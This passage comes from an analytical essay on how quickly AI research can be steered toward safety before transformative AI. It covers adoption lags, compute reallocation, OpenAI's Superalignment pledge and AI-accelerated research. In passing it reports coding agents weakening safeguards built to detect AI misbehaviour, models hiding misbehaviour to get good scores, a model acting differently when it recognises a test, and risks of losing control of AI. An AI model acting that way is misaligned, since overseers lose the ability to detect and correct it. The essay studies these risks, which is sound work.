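Assuming a constant yearly chance makes little difference for the long forecasts. With a median of 24 years, this assumption puts a quarter of the probability before 2036 and a quarter after 2074, while the LEAP experts gave 2039 and 2065 for the same quartiles. Spreading the probability evenly between the experts' dates instead gives shares of about 90 and 65 percent, close to the 87 and 63 percent in the table.

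Uncertainty about the arrival date matters more for short timelines. If AI were certain to arrive in exactly two years, 31 percent of the patenting response would come first, slightly less than the 35 percent when the date is uncertain. But the two-stage figure would fall from 6 percent to about 2 percent. Most of that 6 percent depends on the chance that AI takes much longer than two years, which someone confident about the date can't count on.

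The assumed geometric lag also overstates how much of a slow technology's effect arrives early. With a median of nine years, it puts 14 percent of the effect in place after two years. A technology that follows the S-shaped curve and takes nine years to go from 1 to 50 percent of its eventual users would reach only about 3 percent in the first two years. Some stages can't finish early. If a set of trials always took exactly nine years and the median wait for AI were two years, the trials would have a 4 percent chance of finishing before AI arrived, compared with the 18 percent that the formula gives for that stage.

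The shares are calculated from when the measure takes effect, but a law can take years to negotiate. A two-year delay halves every share in the two-year row, because there is an even chance that AI arrives before the law takes effect. In the 24-year row, the same delay reduces the shares by about 6 percent of their value. If governments instead paused AI development for a year at the start while the steering measure went ahead, the shares in the two-year row would rise from 35 to 46 percent and from 6 to 9 percent.

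Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests a larger correction. The table counts the time until AI reaches a certain ability, but transformative AI also has to change the economy. Suppose the median wait for a superhuman researcher is two years and diffusion then takes a median of 20 more. The shares arriving before the transformation would be about 90 and 64 percent, almost the same as for LEAP's much later date. People who fear that a superintelligence could seize control soon after it is built should use the date AI reaches the ability as the endpoint, because diffusion would give them no extra time. People who worry about AI's effect on jobs have good reason to use a later one.

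The formula also treats the lag in the research response and the wait for transformative AI as independent. They may not be, because the AI advances that shorten the wait might also speed up the research that a steering measure pays for. The 3.7-year lag comes from energy patents. If AI researchers responded with a median lag of one year, 67 percent of the response would arrive in time even with a median wait of two years.

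The value of a measure depends on the size of its full effect as well as the share that arrives in time. In the two-year row, a measure with the extra nine-year stage has to achieve 5.5 times as much in the end as one without it to have the same expected effect before AI arrives. In the 24-year row, 1.4 times as much is enough. This comparison assumes that half of an effect is worth half as much as the whole. That is reasonable for air filters, which protect people in the buildings that have them, but half of a method for aligning AI may protect nobody.

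## How fast AI research has changed direction

AI companies have put some safety methods into their leading models within four months of the first paper, while others took two to five and a half years. Even the slowest took less time than a typical new drug takes. Companies can also move computing power between projects within a few months, though they don't always do so when they have promised to. Experienced researchers are harder to find than computer time. In many cases, therefore, AI research changes direction faster than energy or medicine, contrary to the third premise of the argument that steering comes too late. The premise is closer to the truth for work that depends on training new people.

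### From the first paper to a leading model

The last column of this table assumes a two-year median wait for AI, as in the shortest forecasts. If AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, the chance that it has not arrived after $d$ years is $2^{-d/2}$. This is also the chance that a method started today that takes exactly $d$ years will be ready before AI arrives.

| Method | First paper | First use in a leading model | Time taken | Chance of being in time |
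|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | January to November 2022 | 4.6 to 5.5 years | 15 to 20% |
| Training on written principles | December 2022 | March 2023 | 3 months | 92% |
| Filters trained on written rules | January 2025 | May 2025 | just under 4 months | 90% |
| Interpretability in an audit before release | October 2023 | September 2025 | 2 years | 50% |

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced the modern version of learning from human feedback. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better clip in each pair. A model learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to behave in ways the model scored highly. After about 900 choices, the robot could do a backflip, which would be hard to specify in code.

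In the next and longest stage, OpenAI took 27 months to publish results for a language model, GPT-2, partly because it had no language model worth correcting until 2019. A study of summarising followed a year later. In January 2022 OpenAI made models trained on human ratings the default for its customers, but these were trained only to imitate highly rated answers. The earliest product that OpenAI's documentation lists as trained with the full method dates from November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched.

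Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) replaced many of the human ratings used in training with a written list of principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles, and then an AI judges which of two answers follows them better. Anthropic released its first Claude model three months after the paper. The method reused most of the process for learning from human feedback and changed only the source of the ratings, so the slow stages of development were already complete, much as they were for the COVID-19 vaccines.

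**Filters.** *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), also from Anthropic, described separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers. Anthropic used them in May 2025 to stop Claude Opus 4 from helping people make weapons such as dangerous pathogens. The filters run alongside the main model, so Anthropic could add them without retraining Claude. It also had a deadline, because its safety policy required stronger protections for any model that might give serious help with such weapons, and Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would.

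Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. In October 2023 Anthropic published a way to separate the activity of a very small language model into thousands of recognisable features, such as one for DNA sequences. By May 2024 it had done the same for one of its commercial models. Making the tools useful in an audit took longer. In a trial published in March 2025, Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Anthropic first reported using such tools in its safety assessment of a new model in September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 16 months after it had applied them to a commercial model. When researchers suppressed the features connected with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests.

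The two shortest times in the table are misleading, because a company that invents a method can use it before publishing, and the paper may come near the end of the work. In December 2024, OpenAI described its method for training models on written safety rules, two weeks after releasing o1, a model trained that way. By the table's measure, the time for that method is negative. Learning from human feedback is a better guide to how long a new idea takes, because its inventors published it long before anyone could sell it.

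These are also development times rather than response lags. The spread of reasoning models is a better example of a response. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and it did far better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. Google released a model of this kind in December, the Chinese company DeepSeek in January and Anthropic in February, all within six months of o1's preview. These companies had probably done some of the work already, like the inventors who used existing solar designs in 1973. Even so, they responded quickly compared with drug companies, which still have years of testing ahead if they start a trial six months after a change in the market.

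Reasoning models and learning from human feedback both had obvious commercial value. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Companies will adopt a safety method quickly if it also improves the product, but they may not adopt one that only makes the product safer until a policy or a customer requires it.

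### Methods that have not arrived

The four methods in the table are a poor sample because they all succeeded. The table can't include methods that nobody has adopted yet, however long ago they were invented, because they have no adoption date.

One example is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, who might then be able to supervise work too difficult to check alone. Seven years later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute were still listing the problems to solve before a developer could rely on debate for safety. If debate belonged in the table, its time would be the longest.

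Progress has also been slow on unlearning, which means removing a dangerous capability from a model altogether. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that unlearning would be ideal but had so far been hard to achieve, and that it might damage useful abilities too much to be practical.

Shah and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's approach to safety, which deliberately favours fast methods. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they want "anytime" measures, which a company could quickly add to the way it already trains models. They acknowledge that other approaches could give stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubt that these will be ready in time. This is a sensible way to plan for short timelines, but it means that companies will tend to adopt quick methods. The record of adopted methods is therefore weak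 evidence about how long a more ambitious method would take.

### Two funding programmes

A government that wants more safety research usually has to find people to do it, which delays the start. The UK AI Security Institute announced its Alignment Project in July 2025, with £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. Researchers had until September to apply for up to £1 million each, and the institute announced the first awards, to about 60 projects, in February 2026. Choosing the projects took about five of the seven months between the two announcements. A one-year project that began on the day of the award would finish about 19 months after the July announcement.

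DARPA, the US military's research agency, used prizes instead. It announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023 and asked teams to build systems that could find and repair security flaws in software without human help. In March 2024 it gave seven small companies $1 million each to take part. Seven teams got through a semi-final that August, and Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize a year later. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. DARPA had the teams release their systems as free software.

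The longest stage was the year between the semi-final and the final, which DARPA set by holding both rounds at DEF CON, a hacking conference held every August. Two years is therefore an upper limit on how long the teams needed. The language models they built on also improved in that time, and would have done so without the prize. Still, two years from announcement to working software is quick for a public programme, compared with the roughly two decades between public funding for basic research and a new drug.

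### Moving computing power

A laboratory doesn't need applications or prizes to redirect work it already pays for. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) modelled AI companies as buyers of computing power rather than labour, partly because companies can respond more easily to changes in the price of computing than in researchers' wages. They assumed this without measuring it, but it is hard to dispute because a laboratory can rent chips much sooner than it can train a scientist.

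Moving computing power within one company can be faster still. Gan quotes Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. It describes Anthropic's computing power as "a single, fungible pool" divided among research, model development, customers and internal use. Making the pool fungible took work. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic spent years building the software that assigns jobs to chips from several manufacturers.

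The size of the pool of computing power is much harder to change. Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on future computing power and infrastructure, and some of the contracts last up to 20 years. It warns that it may be left with unsuitable equipment if its needs change.

A quick response to a price may also be in the wrong direction. Cheaper computing power helps a company make its AI both safer and more capable. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a lower price for everyone makes a disaster more likely if greater capability makes safety sufficiently harder to achieve. Subsidizing one developer can also make a disaster more likely, unless the subsidy is large or that developer is much more careful than its rivals. Moving computing power directly to safety research avoids this problem, provided it is actually used for that purpose.

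### How much an early shift could achieve

Gan's model gives some idea of how much early reallocation might help. It covers a takeoff period that starts when AI systems do most AI research and ends when their capabilities exceed those of the best human experts. At full speed, with safety research getting its usual 5 percent of computing power, takeoff in the model lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability that people permanently lose control of AI.

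Each addition to safety knowledge lowers all later risks by the same proportion. If the safety share is $s$, the laboratory learns at

$$y(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

times its normal rate. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, because staff also learn from watching the models they have already released. The other half has diminishing returns. Doubling the safety share to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it sevenfold to 35 percent speeds it up by about 80 percent.

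In one scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If the laboratory spreads the freed computing power evenly over the period, safety research gets 14.8 percent of all computing power throughout, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If the laboratory uses most of it early, the probability falls to 51 percent. In that plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing power and is back to 5 percent by the time capabilities are halfway to their endpoint, around month 15. Using it early protects against more of the later risk and takes less away from customers, because the models are weaker and computing power is scarcer at first.

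These percentages follow from assumed risks. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with a judgement that a stricter safety regime would reduce it to 40 percent. Gan interpreted that regime as a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would have that effect. If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead, the early plan reduces it to 14 percent. These figures affect the size of the benefit much more than they affect the case for spending early.

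The model also assumes that new knowledge makes AI safer immediately, but the record of past methods suggests there is a delay. By Gan's equations, if the extra research under the even plan took six months to affect AI models, the probability of catastrophe would be about 64 percent instead of 58. With a lag of a year, it would be about 71 percent, and three quarters of the benefit would be lost. A three-month lag like that of *Constitutional AI* would have little effect by comparison, but a method as slow as learning from human feedback would arrive after the takeoff period had ended.

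Gan also compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Each percentage point taken from capability research delays the end of the takeoff period by about three days. This gives safety research more time, so the same computing power reduces the danger by 25 percent more than if it came from customers, but customers wait longer for better models. Which source is better depends on how much of a laboratory's computing power already goes to research. In the first half of 2026, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power. Gan concludes from these figures that the computing power for extra safety work should come from capability research.

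The share of AI research that goes to safety is hard to measure. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Gan points out that this estimate relied on best-effort labels. Some work, such as learning from human feedback, is both safety and capability research, so a laboratory could raise its reported safety share by relabelling projects. A low share also doesn't prove that a laboratory neglects safety. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the estimate, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure total effort.

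### OpenAI's pledge

When OpenAI made its four-year, 20 percent pledge in July 2023, it set up a team called Superalignment to do the work. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 people, after both leaders resigned.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more. Tech Brew, summarising a later *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at 1 or 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, not one team.

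OpenAI could have kept the promise quickly, because it reviewed its computing budget every quarter and researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews. But nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The team also lacked a powerful advocate. Ilya Sutskever, its co-leader, had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse from then on, although one said it had existed from the beginning.

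Even if OpenAI had fully honoured its pledge, the computing power it pledged would have become a smaller share of its total, because the pledge was based on what it had in 2023. If a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, 20 percent of today's total is 5 percent of next year's and little more than 1 percent of the total the year after.

A funder or regulator who wants a real reallocation therefore needs an agreed measure, a schedule and someone outside the company to check. Anthropic has proposed such a measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor figures such as how it divides its computing power. It has not promised any particular share, and the six AI and chip companies that signed a White House accord on advanced AI in September 2026 did not either.

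### Researchers take longer to move

The Superalignment team had researchers but too little computing power. A laboratory that followed Gan's early plan could have too few researchers instead, because safety research would get seven times as much computing power overnight with the same number of people to use it.

Economists call the extra expense of changing quickly an adjustment cost, and it usually grows faster than the change itself. A team that doubles in a year has to spend much of its time recruiting and training, and may have to accept weaker candidates. If the cost rises with the square of the number of people hired each year, the total cost of hiring 50 people in one year is five times that of hiring ten a year for five years. Someone who expects transformative AI within two years doesn't have time to spread the hiring over five.

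Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that when the US government spent more on research, a large part of the extra money raised the pay of people who were already doing research. This happened because most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of trained scientists can't rise much in the short run. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. Wages also rose at companies that received no government money, which made their own research more expensive.

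Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Universities hired researchers and built laboratories, and many more scientists applied for grants. Then the budget stopped growing. The share of applications that won funding fell from about 30 percent in 2003 to 20 percent in 2006, and young scientists who had trained during the boom found it hard to start careers. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the episode and recommended raising research budgets more gradually. In energy research, Popp found only indirect signs that rapid growth lowered the quality of papers.

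AI safety research may be easier to expand than medical research. Safety researchers use much the same models, code and mathematics as other AI researchers, so someone who switches to safety keeps most of their skills. Few inventors moved from fossil fuels to clean energy when prices changed, but an oil-refining chemist has more to learn before designing a solar cell than an AI researcher does before working on safety.

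Short fellowships take advantage of how fast AI research can change direction. Anthropic announced one in December 2024 for people with strong technical skills, and didn't require experience in safety research. The first group started in March 2025, with a salary, a budget for computing power and a mentor from the company. By July, less than eight months after the announcement, some of them had published a widely discussed paper showing that one language model can pass its preferences on to another through apparently unrelated data, such as lists of numbers.

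A fellowship of this kind changes what trained people work on, so someone else must already have trained them. It also needs experienced researchers as mentors, and supervising newcomers leaves them less time for their own work. An American doctorate in computer science takes about six years, but its graduates may be able to supervise the next group. A student who starts today has about a 13 percent chance of graduating before transformative AI arrives if the median wait is two years, and an 84 percent chance if it is 24 years, the median of the LEAP experts.

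## Whether AI that does research shortens the lags

AI systems now do a large share of AI research, and their speed shortens some response lags, but only in the stages that AI can carry out. Doctors still need years to test a new drug on patients, and a new safety method still needs computing power for experiments and checks before release. AI also speeds up capability research, which brings transformative AI closer. Faster research therefore helps steering only if safety research speeds up more than capability research, and there is little evidence yet on which speeds up more.

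### The bottleneck rule

Many research projects consist of stages that follow one another. If stage $i$ normally takes a time $L_i$ and AI makes it $s_i$ times as fast, the whole project takes

$$L' = \sum_i \frac{L_i}{s_i}.$$

A stage that AI can't speed up has $s_i = 1$ and keeps its full length, which limits how much AI can shorten the total lag. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps little if much of the work has to happen in sequence.

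A drug might need three years of discovery, six years of trials and one year of review. A safety method might need six months of design and coding, four months of experiments whose length depends on computing power, and two months of checks before release. Suppose AI makes discovery, design and coding ten times as fast and changes nothing else.

| Project | Work that AI speeds up | Work at the old speed | Total before | Total after |
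|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years | 7.3 years |
| Safety method | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 6.6 months |

The drug is ready 27 percent sooner and the safety method 45 percent sooner. Even faster AI would add very little, because the drug would still need seven years and the method six months if discovery and coding took no time at all.

As AI shortens some stages, the others take up a larger share of the total time. The release checks took a sixth of the safety project's time and now take almost a third. Skipping them would have made the project 1.2 times as fast before and would make it 1.4 times as fast now, so a company in a hurry has more to gain by skipping them. For this reason, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, expect competition to push companies into giving AI the review and the decisions as well.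 AI already does much of the review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them.

The rule assumes that each stage can start only after the previous one finishes. But COVID-19 vaccine makers saved a lot of time by running stages in parallel, which did not require faster research.

It also assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of every kind of work. In a July note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa considered what it means that Anthropic was producing eight times as much code. If coding used to be half of a researcher's job and every project still needed the same amount of code, research could at most double, and so could the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise must mean that much of the new code is worth little, or that researchers now use more code per project, perhaps because they test more ideas. Kwa assumed that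 the new code was as good as the old. A standard economic formula, which lets researchers use cheap code in place of other work, then gives

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

times as much output per researcher. Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

### The speed of AI research in 2026

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. From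 these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 percent.

The estimate is still rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in full.

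A doubling is still more than most forecasters seem to have expected by now. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a small survey on whether AI progress would triple in speed for any two-year period before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Progress at one company hasn't tripled, but METR's estimate makes those probabilities look low.

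In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) guesses that AI must have sped up researchers about tenfold to double the overall pace of AI progress. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Faster research speeds up only the algorithms, so they must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra's guess is higher because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

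Anthropic's staff have informally put the figure at about 12. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, though, and a proper experiment has become difficult to run. When METR tried to compare programmers working with and without AI, a growing number refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it, which probably made METR's estimate of the benefit too low.

If Cotra is right, Anthropic's researchers already have about the tenfold speed-up in the drug and safety examples, and it has only doubled the company's progress.

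According to OpenAI figures reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company's agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Task lengths are the time a person would need. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise doesn't measure the agents' ability alone.

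Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The lower rate matters more under the bottleneck rule, because people will spend more and more of their time on whatever the agents can't do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) makes the same prediction and adds that computing power may become a tighter limit as other obstacles shrink. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents did. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

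Pistillo and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, Claude spends around 80 percent of its session time waiting for a person to respond. If whole projects worked like this, an infinitely fast Claude would save only a fifth of the time. But one person can run several sessions at once, so a project may move forward while some of its sessions wait.

The human part is also shrinking quickly. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. In one project, AI agents designed every experiment and people did little more than choose the direction.

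### Choosing better experiments

AI can also reduce the time spent on experiments, even with the same computing power, if it chooses them better than people do. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist harmful prompts. A model or a human expert decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent ran them on a single chip, within 40 hours of chip time. This design measured the choice of experiments separately from programming skill.

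Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically reached the same result in less than half the chip time. Efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

In the safety example, a 2.3-fold speed-up would cut the experiments from 4 months to 1.7, and the whole project from 6.6 months to 4.3. This is probably too optimistic. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so the models' speed at reaching good results has improved faster than their ability to find better ones. The problems were also unusually easy to score, and real projects need far more than one chip.

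Jaffe and Sherburn reran four of the problems without telling the models how they would be scored. The efficiency of both models they tested fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure. If Opus 5.5 lost half its advantage, the safety method would take about 6.1 months, only slightly less than with no improvement in the experiments.

They also checked 540 of the models' solutions for original ideas, and none had a component that was new to the literature. They found none in the human experts' solutions either, which weakens this as evidence against AI's ability to do research. A week's work on a well-defined problem may not give anyone much reason to invent something.

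### Drugs designed with AI

The early record in medicine looks much like the drug example, with faster discovery followed by trials of ordinary length. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease, and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. It had a candidate after about 18 months and started the first human trial in early 2022, within 30 months of beginning the project. Discovery and preclinical work usually take three to six years. After three years of human testing, the drug had completed only a small Phase II trial with 71 patients, whose results came out in 2025. Patients on the highest dose did better than those on a placebo.

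AI might also save time by designing drugs that fail less often. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues calculated that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate. The Phase II success rate was about 40 percent, similar to that of other drugs, though only about ten AI-discovered drugs had got that far. Since Phase I mainly tests safety, AI may be better at designing safe molecules than at identifying what causes a disease. Fewer failures would mean more new drugs for the same money, but each successful drug would still have to go through its trials.

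### Less time to use the faster research

AI that speeds up safety research also speeds up capability research. Suppose that without AI's help, transformative AI would be 24 months away and research on the safety method would take 12 months, or 50 percent of the time available. If AI cuts the research on the method to 6.6 months but also halves the time left to 12 months, the research takes 55 percent of the time available. That is a slightly larger share than before, even though the research is much faster.

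If the safety lag shrinks by a factor $a$ and the time left by a factor $c$, the share of the time left that the lag takes up changes by a factor of $c/a$. In the example, $c$ is 2 and $a$ is about 1.8. The chance of finishing in time depends on the same ratio. With a constant yearly chance of AI, a project of length $d$ finishes first with probability $2^{-d/m}$, where $m$ is the median wait:

| Project | Time it takes | Median wait for AI | Chance of finishing first |
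|---|---|---|---|
| Safety method without AI's help | 12 months | 24 months | 71% |
| Safety method with AI's help | 6.6 months | 12 months | 68% |
| Drug without AI's help | 10 years | 10 years | 50% |
| Drug with AI's help | 7.3 years | 5 years | 36% |

The drug loses far more than the safety method, because most of its time goes into trials that AI hasn't sped up. Air filters, power stations and other equipment that someone has to build and install would lose in the same way.

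However, halving the wait in Lifland and colleagues' forecast would count the acceleration twice, because they already allow for faster AI research when they predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. It is also unfair to compare such a forecast with lags from before AI did research, since that assumes AI speeds up AI research in general but not safety research. If the median wait is two years with the acceleration included, a safety method that still takes 12 months has a 71 percent chance of being ready in time, and one that takes 6.6 months has an 83 percent chance.

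People can also change the relative speed. In the safety example, shortening the experiments from 4 months to 3.4 would bring the method back to 50 percent of the time available. A laboratory could try to do this by giving safety research more computing power. This becomes more useful as AI takes over the coding, because the experiments grow from a third of the project to about 60 percent. Extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once, so they shorten a project less when researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next.

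Slowing capability research would also improve the ratio. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). But a partial slowdown may only move the work elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted research with its Astra models because they might have had critical hacking abilities. Within a week, the computing power used for training experiments on Astra fell by 59 percent, and work on other models made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

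### Why safety may gain less

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives two main reasons to think that safety will fall behind. One is that success in safety is harder to measure. A capability researcher can have AI try hundreds of training recipes and keep the one with the highest score. A safety researcher who does this may end up with a model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour, because that also produces a good score. The other reason is that AI agents can't yet produce safety research that people can trust without checking. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its own coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to detect problematic behaviour by AI. If people have to check AI's safety work more carefully than its other work, the checks will delay safety research more.

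When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, the models' efficiency fell by half. Since efficiency doubles every three months, this suggests that the handicap would put AI about three months behind on research that is hard to score. Both models lost a similar share, so there is no sign that the gap is widening. A three-month delay would matter a lot if the time left were a year, but very little if it were ten. The real handicap may be larger, because none of the models had a reason to deceive the researcher.

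The other reason is that institutions don't speed up just because research does. Governments already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and workers need time to retrain. Suppose research on a safety method can't start until a law passes, which takes two years. AI that cuts the research from 12 months to 6.6 reduces the total only from 36 months to 30.6, or by 15 percent. Chan and colleagues also worry that fast progress could push governments into hasty rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

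The bottleneck rule suggests starting with the work that AI can't speed up. A funder who expects AI to do most of the coding a year from now can postpone some of it until then, but has good reason to start negotiating rules, ordering computing power or setting up trials now.

### Why safety may gain as much or more

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. This would remove one of the slowest steps in redirecting AI research, finding and training people. A laboratory could give an AI agent a safety problem as soon as it had the computing power to run the agent. Experienced people would still have to choose the problems and check the answers, so the shortage of these people would last longer than any shortage of agents.

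Safety research may also depend more on labour than capability research does, if Anthropic is right that it usually needs less computing power. Under a formula like Cotra and Kwa's, a tenfold speed-up in labour makes research $10^{0.5} \approx 3.2$ times as fast if labour and computing power have equal weight. If labour had a weight of 70 percent, research would be $10^{0.7} \approx 5$ times as fast. The 70 percent is only an illustration, and it wouldn't apply to safety methods that require training large models. But faster labour could help theory, or the writing of better tests, more than it helps capability research.

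Chan and colleagues add that AI researchers are in some ways easier to supervise than human ones, because they leave detailed records of their work and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI can also help build the monitoring tools. If it takes over routine coding, human researchers could use the saved time for supervision, although they might use it for capability research instead.

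Defensive technologies could benefit as well. An AI system that finds flaws in software lets defenders repair them sooner, but attackers can use it too, so the outcome depends largely on who gets it first. Better AI forecasting might help governments anticipate attacks with dangerous weapons.

Fast progress can also make institutions act. At OpenAI, work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed this to new staff, transfers from other teams and the aftermath of a July security incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face. That is a fast response by the standards of energy or medicine. But the increase measures where researchers directed their effort, not whether AI made safety researchers faster than their colleagues.

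OpenAI says it can't assume safety will keep pace. Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies measure the two kinds of research separately, starting with staff surveys and tests of how well AI does each. Controlled experiments would be more reliable but take much more effort. Anthropic's staff already report how much faster AI makes them, so the company could begin by publishing its safety teams' answers alongside those of other staff.

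## Whether only effects before transformative AI count

The fourth premise of the argument that steering comes too late, that only effects arriving before transformative AI matter, is too strict. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and if it comes late, slow measures may take effect in time. People may also be able to influence AI during the takeoff period, and governments or companies may be able to delay transformative AI. But the only delay a leading company has accepted so far is two weeks per model, and late effects won't matter if people lose control of AI first.

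### Planning for more than one date

Suppose someone gives equal odds to a median wait for transformative AI of two years, as in the shortest forecasts, and one of 24 years, as in the LEAP experts' forecast. Suppose also that a steering measure works in two stages, the first with the energy patent lag and the second with a nine-year median. By the two-clock formula, 6 percent of the measure's effect would arrive before transformative AI in the short case and 63 percent in the long case, or 35 percent on average. The long case therefore contributes more to the measure's value, unless an effect that arrives in time is worth about ten times as much in the short case.

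This break-even number depends on how likely the short case is and how slow the measure is:

| Probability of the short case | Break-even for the research response alone | Break-even with a nine-year second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 times | 40 times |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| 80% | 0.6 times | 2.5 times |

In *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that people who want to reduce the risks of AI should give extra weight to the possibility that it comes early, because their help might be worth much more in that case. Only those already working on the problem could help, so each of them would make more difference than if AI came late, after many other people had had time to work on it.

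Whether this makes a tenfold difference depends on how fast safety work grows. If each doubling of the total work ever done is equally valuable, an extra year of work is worth ten times as much when the total is a tenth of the size. If the total grows by 11 percent a year, it will be about ten times as large in 24 years as in two, just enough to make the two cases equally important. At 5 percent a year, it will be only about three times as large.

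Safety work at OpenAI grew much faster than that in 2026, by 77 percent in eight months, but no field can keep up that rate for very long. Clancy describes a more lasting reason to expect safety work to grow. In standard economic models, people become more willing to accept slower economic growth in exchange for safety as they get richer, and health has taken a rising share of research spending for decades. If transformative AI comes late, a richer world will probably have spent far more on making it safe.

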